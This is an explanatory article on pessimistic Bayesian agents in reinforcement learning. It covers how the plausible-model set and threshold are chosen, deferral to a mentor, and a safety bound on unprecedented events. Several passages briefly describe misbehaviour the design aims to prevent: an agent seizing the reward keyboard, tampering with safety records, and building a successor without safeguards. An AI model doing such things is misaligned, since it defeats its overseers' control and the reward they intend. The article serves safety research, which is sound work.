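# Choosing the plausible-model set and the pessimism parameter in pessimistic Bayesian agents

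## What is a pessimistic Bayesian agent, and what must its designer choose?

A pessimistic Bayesian agent is a theoretical design for a machine that must act in a world it does not fully understand, where some mistakes are permanent. The agent assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about how its world works. It judges each plan by its outcome under the worst of the hypotheses that still look plausible. When no plan looks good enough by this test, a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another program, takes over. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defined the agent and proved its main properties.

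In a complicated world, nobody can list every bad outcome, so a designer cannot simply program a machine to avoid them all. Cohen and Hutter therefore wanted a kind of caution that does not depend on such a list.

### Histories, models and values

The design belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which in Cohen and Hutter's set-up is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns to every possible history a next action, or probabilities for the possible actions, so it covers the agent's behavior at every future step.

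A world-model, written ν, is a hypothesis about the agent's environment. It assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the whole history and the action just taken. One world-model, the true environment μ, generates what the agent sees, but the agent does not know which one it is. The agent starts with a prior weight on each model, the probability that the model is the true one before any evidence arrives. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The results are called posterior weights, and the agent is called Bayesian because this update is Bayes' rule.

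In a made-up case with two world-models, a lever pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 under model A and 0.3 under model B, and otherwise pays 0. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each model, pulls the lever and receives 1. Multiplying each weight by the probability of that reward gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives posterior weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A second payout changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. B becomes unlikely but keeps a positive weight, because it also allows payouts. Only an observation with probability zero under a model removes that model permanently.

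To compare policies the agent needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. It uses the expected discounted sum, in which a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A factor of 1 − γ in front keeps the result between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − γ) × E[ reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + … ]

E is the expectation over the futures that a given policy and world-model allow, starting from the current history. If the reward is the same at every step, the value equals that reward. With γ = 0.9, the next ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. Because the value depends on the world-model, a policy has one value for each model, and an agent that is still uncertain about which model is right needs a way to handle the differences among these values.

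### When mistakes are permanent

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes an easier world than this. It commonly assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that what comes next depends only on the current state, so the agent meets the same situations again and again. Another common assumption is ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Some set-ups return the agent to the start from time to time.

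Cohen and Hutter make none of these assumptions. Their world may respond to the entire history. They point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, and even if it did, the world might have changed in the meantime, so "the mentor once did this here" would not show that doing it again is safe. An agent also doesn't always get a second chance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The paper also describes a minimal case called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result there without a further assumption or outside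 help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that is sure to become optimal eventually in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program could work out). It proves that if the true environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent will either be destroyed or become so incapacitated that it can no longer reach its own destruction. Such an agent can never rule out that one more attempt at some course of action would bring maximal reward for good, so it has to keep trying everything, including actions that destroy it.

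That theorem's low standard of success makes the result worse. "Optimal" there means only doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it makes the best of the trap. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

The standard reference point for worlds this general is AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It maximises expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more on that weighted average, though others may earn more in a particular world. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

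AIXI's exploration is limited. Cohen and colleagues analyze a simpler related agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. Early on, trying the uncertain action is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the certain action, so the agent gives up on it. This is not a safety property, even though it looks sensible here. Ebtekar and Cohen note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

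### Planning for the worst plausible world

Unlike AIXI, Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case instead of an average, and it leaves exploration to someone else.

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds the most probable ones to a plausible set until the set covers more than a fixed share of the total weight, the threshold β. It calculates a policy's value in each model in the set and takes the lowest as the policy's pessimistic value. It prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". The calculation has the form of a game against an adversary who picks the world after seeing the agent's plan. An earlier agent by Sunehag and Hutter instead assumed the best case over a set of models, to encourage exploration.

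An agent that avoids novelty discovers little on its own, so it needs the mentor. The mentor chooses the action whenever the agent asks, and the agent is more likely to ask when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent expects in its own worst case. It always asks if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. The mentor need not be an expert or recognise danger. In some other designs a human watches the machine and blocks harmful actions, but a person may fail to see that a long and unfamiliar sequence of actions ends in catastrophe, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. Cohen and Hutter rely only on the mentor's own actions being safe. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, that the probability of asking falls to zero, and that with β close enough to 1 the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind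 of event.

This example, again with invented numbers, shows how averaging differs from planning for the worst. There are two world-models and two policies. Model A has a posterior weight of 99% and model B has 1%.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Weighted average | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel | 0.90 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the two models picks the novel policy, since a likely gain outweighs a 1% chance of ruin. It would do the same at a 30% chance of ruin, because the novel policy would still average 0.63, against 0.60 for the familiar one. This happens partly because no disaster can score below 0, so the agent can lose at most 0.60 by giving up the familiar policy. An agent that plans for the worse of the two models keeps the familiar policy.

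Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of the same contrast, in which people in Oxford reward an agent by entering a number at a keyboard. The agent's experience may fit two world-models, one in which reward follows how satisfied the people are and one in which it is whatever number is entered, no matter who enters it. A purely Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard as an experiment, because it would find out which model is right and could adjust afterwards. If a pessimistic agent's plausible set contains both models, the value it assigns to seizing the keyboard can be no higher than the value in the satisfaction model, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation, not proof, and add that, in the spirit of pessimism, the concern about the Bayesian agent deserves to be taken more seriously than the reassurance about the pessimistic one.

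The designer needs a threshold that excludes some models from the set the agent plans against. If the agent planned for the worst of all the models in a class as broad as all computable worlds, there would always be one that fits everything seen so far and predicts zero reward from then on, whatever the agent does. Every policy would then score 0, and the agent would never act on its own.

### Four choices

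The designer of a pessimistic Bayesian agent must choose a class of world-models, a prior over that class, a rule for picking out the plausible models, and a threshold.

The class matters because all the guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true model is in the class. Bayes' rule can only shift weight among models already there. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption as innocuous if the class is large enough, and suggest the set of semicomputable worlds, which is slightly broader than the computable ones. However, nobody can do the calculation for that class. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple, and Suwandi points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) that any implementation replaces the ideal predictor with an approximation.

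*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a deeper objection. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise describes realizability as "implausible for open-ended deployment". This is a good objection to any machine that could be built, and the theorems about the ideal agent do not answer it. The designer can still broaden the model class to make it more likely to contain the truth, or something near it. The obstacle to doing so is mostly computation.

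A standard proposal also exists for the prior, which is to favour simple worlds, as AIXI does. The designer must still choose a programming language in which to measure simplicity, and some choices are terrible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) recalls Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may never test this belief, but a mentor who departs from the policy and still collects rewards refutes it. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time at the start and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could put a large weight on the truth.

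The remaining two choices, the selection rule and the threshold β, have no such support. One way to select plausible models is to rank them and add them to the set until it reaches a total weight, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) uses a different cutoff, α, for a similar purpose. Cohen and Hutter prove what happens as β approaches 1 and mention 95% and 99% as illustrations, without recommending either. In the table above, a threshold of 0.95 leaves out model B, since A alone covers 99% of the weight, and the pessimistic agent then picks the same novel policy as the averaging one. A threshold of 0.995 includes B and reverses the decision, although the world and the evidence are the same. The designer therefore needs some basis for choosing the rule and the threshold.

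## How does the agent decide which world-models are plausible?

At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent fills its plausible set from the top of the ranking by posterior weight. It stops as soon as the total weight exceeds the threshold β, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, and then picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Writing V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in world-model ν, this choice is

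chosen policy = the π that maximises [ the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in the plausible set ].

The total weight must exceed β, so if the top two models hold exactly 0.80 of the weight and β is 0.80, the agent adds a third. When two models have the same weight, the agent may rank either one first. Since the weights of all models add up to 1 and β is below 1, the set is always finite, even if the class of models is infinite.

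The agent recomputes the set of plausible models at every step. The set depends on the whole history, so a model can drop out and later return. The agent chooses a policy for the entire future but carries out only its next action before choosing again.

The agent considers only deterministic policies, which never choose at random. Cohen and Hutter remark that some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is true within a single model, but choosing at random can raise the worst value across several models. In the "Heaven or Hell" case, suppose both versions of the world are plausible, with a reward of 1 forever in heaven and 0 forever in hell. Each action then has a pessimistic value of 0, while a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 in both versions. An agent that could toss the coin would accept an even chance of hell forever. Because this agent can't, every policy has a pessimistic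 value of 0, and it asks the mentor.

### Five models and two plans

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent has five world-models and chooses between two plans. The example leaves out the chance that the agent asks the mentor for other reasons.

| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Value of familiar plan | Value of novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
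| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.75 the plausible set contains models 1 and 2. The familiar plan has a pessimistic value of 0.60 and the novel plan 0.80, so the agent takes the novel plan. The other thresholds work the same way:

| Threshold β | Plausible set | Familiar plan, worst case | Novel plan, worst case | Decision |
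|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1, 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Novel plan |
| 0.90 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Novel plan |
| 0.96 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.55 | 0 | Familiar plan |
| 0.98 | all five | 0 | 0 | Ask the mentor |

The agent's decision is the same for every value of the threshold β below 0.92, switches to the familiar plan at 0.92, and switches to asking the mentor at 0.97. A designer could therefore raise β from 0.10 to 0.91 without changing what this agent does, but raising it from 0.96 to 0.97 would stop the agent from acting on its own.

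Raising β can only add models, so it can never increase a plan's pessimistic value. But a higher β does not always lead the agent to choose the familiar plan. Suppose the novel plan's value were 0.3 under model 4 instead of 0, and that under model 5 the familiar plan's value were 0.1 and the novel plan's 0.3. As β rose, the agent would switch from the novel plan to the familiar one and then back.

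Ties between models' weights can also change what the agent does. If models 4 and 5 each had a weight of 0.04 and β were 0.95, only one of them would enter the set, and the rule does not specify which. The agent would take the familiar plan if model 4 entered, but ask the mentor if model 5 did.

New evidence has much the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose β stays at 0.98 and the agent makes an observation that is twice as probable under models 1, 2 and 3 as under models 4 and 5. If the plans keep their values, the top four models now hold 98.4% of the weight, so model 5 drops out and the agent takes the familiar plan instead of asking. After three such observations, the top three models hold 98.9%, and the agent takes the novel plan.

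### The optimistic agent it came from

Cohen and Hutter based their rule on an optimistic agent from Sunehag and Hutter (2012), *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, which considers a finite class of worlds without randomness. The agent picks the world in which it could get the most reward, follows the best policy for that world, and picks again when an observation contradicts its choice. If no observation ever does, the agent collects all the reward that the chosen model predicted, so its behavior is optimal even if the model is false.

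Sunehag and Hutter (2015) defined the general version in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes the maximum over both policies and a finite set of environments, and recalculates at every step. The designer supplies the set to suit what is known about the problem. Cohen and Hutter replaced the maximum over environments with a minimum, and the designer's set with the most probable models.

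An optimistic agent explores because a plan that might be excellent stays attractive until experience shows otherwise. In the five-model example, an optimist takes the novel plan at every threshold, since model 1 is always in the set and the plan's value under model 1 is 0.90. If model 4 is true, the optimist finds out by taking the plan and losing all future reward.

Sunehag and Hutter recognised the danger and suggested that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some model, then choose optimistically among the rest. In the heaven-and-hell case this rules out both actions, and they concluded that the agent would have to consider both. Cohen and Hutter's agent can instead defer to the mentor when both actions are ruled out.

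In worlds with randomness, a bad model may never become strictly impossible, so Sunehag and Hutter needed another way to discard models. Their agent drops a model when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fixed fraction z of the highest probability that any model assigns. The chance of ever dropping the true environment is then at most z times the number of other models. With eleven models and z = 0.01, that bound is 10%. This gives z a clear meaning in a small class, but the bound gives no guarantee when the class is infinite.

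### Which models are certain to be in the set

A model with a posterior weight of at least 1 − β always belongs to the plausible set. The other models' weights sum to at most β, and the agent keeps adding models until the total exceeds β, so it must include this one. In the example, model 5 has a weight of 0.03 and enters the set at β = 0.97.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At β = 0.94, model 4 is in the set even though its weight of 0.05 is less than 0.06.

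Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on this fact. They apply it to the zero-reward variant, a copy of the true environment in which reward stops permanently once a particular event happens. This model is in the set as long as its weight stays above 1 − β, so a designer can include it without writing it down or knowing which event it concerns. The same holds for the true environment, and whenever that is in the set, a policy's pessimistic value cannot be higher than its real value.

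### Thresholds near 0 and near 1

If β is lower than the weight of the most probable model, the plausible set contains only that model, and the agent plans as if it were certainly true. Statisticians call this approach maximum a posteriori inference. Based on an informal argument, Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to come close to optimal behavior and to do better than a human at most tasks. In the five-model example, any β below 0.50 is low enough to leave a single model. In a large class, however, the top model may hold only 1% of the weight, and a β of 0.05 would then admit several models.

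As the threshold rises toward 1, the set takes in less and less probable models. If the model class is very broad, the set eventually includes a model that fits the whole history but predicts no further reward. That model's weight may be tiny, but it is positive, so a high enough threshold below 1 will include it, and the agent then asks the mentor.

This describes what happens at a fixed moment as β rises. If β stays fixed and time passes, the next positive reward rules out that model. Another model, in which rewards end one step later, still fits the history. But the prior weights of all such models sum to at most 1, so models in which rewards end late enough have almost no weight.

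Cohen and Hutter give a rough guide to the thresholds in between. If the evidence supports some generalisation about the world with more than 99% confidence, a 99% pessimistic agent should usually act on it. The guide is rough because the agent ranks models by their individual weights. Suppose a plan has value 0 under one model with 5% of the weight, and a high value under 95 other models with 1% each. The agent is 95% confident that the plan is good, but the plan's pessimistic value is 0 at every threshold because the 5% model ranks first.

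### Finding the set without an infinite sum

To calculate a posterior weight exactly, the agent would have to divide by a sum over all its models, and there may be infinitely many. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that avoids the full sum. It goes through the models in order of prior weight and multiplies each prior weight by the probability the model gives to the history. These probabilities are at most 1, so the unchecked models can add at most their total prior weight to the sum.

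Suppose that β is 0.75 and the prior weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. The history has probability 0.2 under the first model, 0.8 under the second, 0.1 under the third and 0.2 under the fourth. Multiplying each model's prior weight by this probability gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.325. The unchecked models have a total prior weight of 0.0625, so the full sum lies between 0.325 and 0.3875.

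These bounds are enough to determine the plausible set. The second model holds at most 0.20 / 0.325, or 62%, of the posterior weight, which is too little to form the set alone. Together, the first two hold at least 0.30 / 0.3875, or 77%, which is more than β. No unchecked model can outrank either of them, because the largest remaining prior weight is about 0.03. The plausible set is therefore these two models, and the agent needed to check only four to find it. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the algorithm checks another model. With infinitely many models still possible, it would run forever only if the weights of the top models added up to exactly β.

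The agent uses the same algorithm to draw a model at random from the posterior when it decides whether to ask the mentor. It picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and takes the last model to enter the set, so the chance of drawing a model equals its posterior weight.

Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm differs slightly from their definition. The definition uses one world-model from the set for the whole future, while the algorithm takes the minimum again at each future step, so the worst model can change along the way. If a plan yields rewards of 0 and then 1 in one model, and 1 and then 0 in another, its average reward is 0.5 in both, ignoring discounting, but the algorithm counts 0 at both steps. The algorithm can therefore value a plan lower than the definition does, but never higher, apart from a small error from cutting off the distant future.

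### Agreement with experience

For the plausible set to be useful, its models should become accurate as the agent learns. Cohen and Hutter prove that they do in their Merging of Top Opinions lemma. For any fixed β below 1, the greatest total variation distance between the true environment and any model in the plausible set shrinks to 0 over time with probability 1. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event, however distant.

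The lemma assumes realizability and extends two earlier results. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that the weighted average of all the models merges with the truth in this sense. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves the same for the single most probable model, which is the case of β near 0.

The proof relies on each model's posterior weight converging to a limit. Hutter showed that a model either merges with the truth or has a weight that tends to 0. This is not enough for an infinite class, because the weight might keep moving to new, more complicated models that each fade in turn. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by showing that the limits of all the weights add up to 1. A finite number of models therefore hold more than β of the weight in the long run. Eventually a model needs at least some fixed weight to enter the set, and only finitely many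 models have that much from then on. All of these merge with the truth, so the greatest distance among them goes to 0.

The designer cannot tell from the lemma how long this will take. Hutter gives the example of a world that produces 1s for n steps and 0s from then on. A model that always predicts 1 makes no mistakes for the first n steps, and n can be arbitrarily large. The agent also may never find out which model is true, because several models may stay in the set forever, with predictions that differ less and less.

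### Actions nobody has tried

The lemma also covers only what the agent experiences. Cohen and Hutter apply it to their agent and obtain accurate predictions about the agent's own behavior, including the steps on which the mentor acts. Two models can agree on all of this and still disagree about an action that neither the agent nor the mentor ever takes.

In the five-model example, suppose everyone follows the familiar plan, and this experience reduces the weights of models 2, 3 and 5 to almost nothing. Suppose also that models 1 and 4 make identical predictions about the familiar plan. Following it therefore can't distinguish them, and their weights stay in a ratio of ten to one, at about 0.91 and 0.09. With β = 0.96, both models remain in the set and the agent keeps to the familiar plan. With β = 0.90, model 1's weight exceeds β, so the set contains only model 1 and the agent takes the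 novel plan, whose value is 0 under model 4. More experience of the familiar plan would not change either decision.

Hutter warned that a similar result of his, on estimating the value of a fixed policy, is "weaker than it may appear". An agent that follows the policy with the highest estimated value often does badly because it does not explore enough. Suwandi similarly points out that training does not constrain a model's predictions for situations absent from the training data, and that a planner tends to favor the untested options its model overrates.

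Pessimism counters that pull as long as the plausible set includes a model that predicts a bad outcome, but it does not supply the missing information. The mentor can supply some of it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the plausible models also become accurate about another policy if every action is always at least some fixed fraction as likely under the agent's actual behavior as under that policy. The mentor's policy meets this condition as long as the agent's probability of asking the mentor stays above some positive level. If the mentor never tries the novel plan either, models 1 and 4 can disagree about it forever.

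## How does the threshold limit the chance of an unprecedented harmful event?

Experience cannot rule out a model that predicts disaster only after an action nobody has tried. Cohen and Hutter built their safety guarantee, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, on this fact. The theorem says that if an event has never happened and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Cohen (2023) called the result "without precedent in the literature" in the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*.

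### The guarantee

An event E is a set of histories, each ending with an action. E happens at a given step if the history up to and including that step's action belongs to the set, so it happens when the agent or the mentor acts, before the next observation arrives. One example is "the agent presses the red button." Another, from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Whether a history belongs to E can depend on facts the agent never observes, such as where a cable leads, so E may be a catastrophe that nobody notices at the time.

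For any event that meets a condition on its complexity, the theorem gives this bound:

chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The zero-reward variant μ_E is a copy of μ in which reward is permanently zero once E happens. The relative weight c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by w(μ).

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long, except for the steps on which the mentor chooses the action. Dividing 1 − β by ten also divides the bound by ten, so a designer who knew the two weights could make the bound as small as they liked.

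### Which models the class must contain

The zero-reward variant, μ_E, can protect against E only if it belongs to the agent's model class. A short list of hand-written models would probably omit it, and a designer who knows neither E nor μ cannot add it. Cohen and Hutter therefore include every world-model that some program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and they assume that the true environment, μ, is within those limits. A program for μ_E can then run the program for μ, check after each action whether E has happened, and switch to zero reward if it has.

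Because the program repeats this check at every step, the time limit for recognising E is tighter than the limit for the world-models. Suppose a world-model may use a number of operations proportional to t² over its first t steps. A check that takes about t operations at step t fits within this limit, since the checks total no more than about t² operations, but one that takes t² operations does not, because the total grows like t³. If the designer allows any polynomial time limit, the difference disappears, since multiplying a polynomial by t gives another polynomial.

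The designer therefore needs an upper limit on how hard the harmful event is to recognise, but does not need to define the event. Cohen and Hutter add that other model classes would work, as long as each model's zero-reward variants for the relevant events are also in the class. Without these variants, the theorem does not apply at any threshold.

Membership in the class ensures only that the variant has some positive weight. The size of that weight depends on the prior, which Cohen and Hutter leave open. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, c_E is about 2⁻ᵏ if μ_E takes k more bits to write down than μ. Most of those bits describe E. Cohen and colleagues make this calculation for a similar model, in which a person behaves as usual until E happens and then switches to another policy. The relative weight they can guarantee shrinks as the length of the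 shortest program that recognises E grows. An agent therefore generally needs a higher threshold to avoid a more complex event.

### Why the variant keeps its weight

Until E happens, the true environment μ and its variant μ_E make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed, as it did for models 1 and 4 in the earlier example. The variant's weight remains c_E times that of the true environment. If c_E is 0.001 and the true environment's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the variant's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.0006.

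*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies the same reasoning to tampering with safety records. One hypothesis is that a warning label marks actual harm, and another is that it marks whatever the recording system reports as harm. The two make the same predictions while the recording system works, so the data cannot favor either one. If tampering is harmful under the first hypothesis, a system that keeps both in its plausible set could avoid the first act of tampering.

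A fixed ratio is not enough, however, because both weights can fall together. The true environment loses weight whenever something happens to which it assigned a lower probability than the other models did. In the earlier lever example, suppose model A is true and starts with a weight of 0.5. With probability 0.9, the lever pays and A's weight rises to 0.75. With probability 0.1, it does not pay and A's weight falls to 0.125.

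The proof uses the inverse of this weight, which starts at 2 and moves to either 1.33 or 8. Its expected value after the pull is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as before. Cohen and Hutter show that the inverse weight of the truth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, whatever policy the agent follows.

Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that a nonnegative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value to at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a bet on a share whose price behaves like a martingale. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it only if that happened, and profit on average, which is impossible with a martingale.

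The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example showing that no general bound could be much lower. The true model gives a certain first observation a probability of 1%, while its only rival gives it 100%. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.1, there is a 1% chance that this observation occurs and the model's weight falls to about 0.0011, or 1.1% of its prior value. The weight never recovers, because the two models agree about everything afterwards.

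### Why the agent then avoids the event

The variant is certain to be in the plausible set while its posterior weight is above 1 − β. Its weight is c_E times that of the true environment, so this holds while the true environment's weight is above (1 − β)/c_E. By Doob's inequality, the chance that this weight ever falls to that level is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), which is the bound in the theorem.

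While the variant is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of 0, because the variant predicts zero reward from then on. The agent therefore prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value and asks the mentor if there is none, so it does not cause E.

Sometimes every action causes E. For example, E could be "this is step 1,000", which happens at that step whatever anyone does. If the plausible set contains the zero-reward variant for this event, the agent lets the mentor act at step 1,000, even though there is nothing special about that step.

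### How high the threshold must be

Suppose that w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and that c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. These invented weights are generous, because under the prior that halves a model's weight for each bit, they correspond to a 20-bit program for the whole world and 10 more bits for the event. Three characters of ordinary text take 24 bits.

The product of the two weights is about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, the designer must make 1 − β no larger than a hundredth of that, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹². This means setting β to about 0.9999999999907. Other thresholds give these bounds:

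| 1 − β | Bound on the chance that the agent is first to cause E |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² (β = 0.99) | 10.7 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,074 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.07 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.107 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.011 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the bounds in the first three rows rule nothing out, and a 99% pessimistic agent has no guarantee against this event.

The proof's conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an agent that doesn't meet them can still be safe. As the five-model example showed, a model can enter the plausible set with less weight than 1 − β, and the variant may need far less. Suppose the true environment holds 50% of the posterior weight, the variant holds 0.05%, and 5,000 other models hold about 0.01% each. The variant then ranks second, so it is in the set at every threshold from 0.5 upward.

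Other models in the set may also predict a bad outcome from E. If E does lower the agent's reward, the true environment also gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Doob's inequality allows for the worst case, whereas the true environment usually gains weight as evidence comes in. The actual chance of failure could be tiny even where the bound is in the millions, but a designer cannot determine from the theorem whether it is.

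Part of the difficulty comes from w(μ), which a period of mentor-led steps could raise. Ebtekar and Cohen call the 2020 bound "looser" than their own because it depends on the environment's complexity. But c_E also matters, since even if the agent began almost certain of the truth, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻⁵ to keep the chance of failure for the same event to 1%.

### One threshold for many events

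The theorem covers one event at a time, but designers usually worry about more than one kind of disaster. The usual way to combine such guarantees is to add up the chances of failure. With a thousand events and a 1% chance for each, the sum is 1,000%, which puts no useful limit on the overall chance of failure.

Cohen and Hutter do not discuss this problem, but a better answer follows from their proof. The only random quantity in its last steps is the lowest weight that the true environment ever reaches, and this is the same for every event. Choose a floor c, and suppose the true environment's weight always stays above (1 − β)/c by some margin. Then for every event with a relative weight of at least c, the zero-reward variant keeps a weight above 1 − β until that event happens. The plausible set contains all of these variants at once, so the agent avoids all the events at once. This gives

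chance that the agent is ever the first to cause any such event ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

The formula doesn't sum over events because every failure the proof allows comes from the same unlucky outcome. Like the theorem, it assumes that the true environment is in the model class and that each event is within the limits on computation.

With the weights used above, a β of 0.9999999999907 therefore covers every event with a relative weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰, and the total chance of failure is about 1%. Up to a billion zero-reward variants could qualify, since each needs a prior weight of only 2⁻³⁰. Adding up their individual failure chances would give a bound of about ten million.

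The designer does not have to list these events or decide which are bad. But the agent will also avoid every harmless or useful novelty above the floor, unless the mentor introduces it.

### Harm that arrives later

An action can do harm long after the agent takes it. Suppose an agent controls a reservoir and acts once a minute. If it opens a certain gate at noon, water will reach the town below at six o'clock, whatever anyone does in the meantime. Let E be the event that water reaches the town. Opening the gate does not make E happen at noon, so the theorem does not rule out that action. Just before six, every possible action makes E happen. Every policy then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent asks the mentor, who is in charge when the flood arrives. The guarantee therefore holds even though the agent caused the flood.

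Planning gives the agent some reason to leave the gate shut, depending on its discount factor. In the zero-reward variant, a plan that opens the gate can earn rewards for only 360 more steps. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry almost all the weight, so the plan's value can still be close to 1. With γ = 0.999, they carry about 30% of the weight, so the plan's pessimistic value is at most 0.30, and the agent would prefer a safe plan worth 0.60.

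The designer can get a guarantee about the gate itself by applying the theorem to a different event, "this action will probably lead to a flood". This event happens at noon, as the gate opens, so the agent avoids opening the gate if the corresponding variant is in its plausible set. But the new event may be more complex than the flood, because a program can recognise a flood from water-level readings in the history, but has to predict the future to recognise an action that will probably cause one.

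The extra description can be short because the program for the variant already contains the true environment and can run it forward. It must still specify how far to look ahead, what counts as "probably", and how the agent or mentor will behave in the meantime. Computation time may be a bigger obstacle. If each step has ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward, looking 20 steps ahead by brute force means examining 10²⁰ futures. In theory, a fixed look-ahead only multiplies the computation time by a constant, which a polynomial time limit can allow. But if the look-ahead grows in proportion to the length of the history, brute-force computation time grows faster than any polynomial. The variant may then fall outside the model class, in which case the agent's guarantee would cover the flood but not the gate.

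Ebtekar and Cohen point out a similar danger for their own agent. It might build a successor without the same safeguards, and a mentor who took over afterwards could be unable to stop the successor.

### Actions the mentor would never take

One useful choice of E is the event of taking an action that the mentor would never take in the current situation, meaning one to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of zero. The mentor cannot cause this event, and by the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes such an action.

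The corollary applies only if a program can compute, within the time and memory limits, which actions the mentor would never take. For a human mentor, that program might be enormous, which would make c_E correspondingly small. The corollary also permits any action that the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking.

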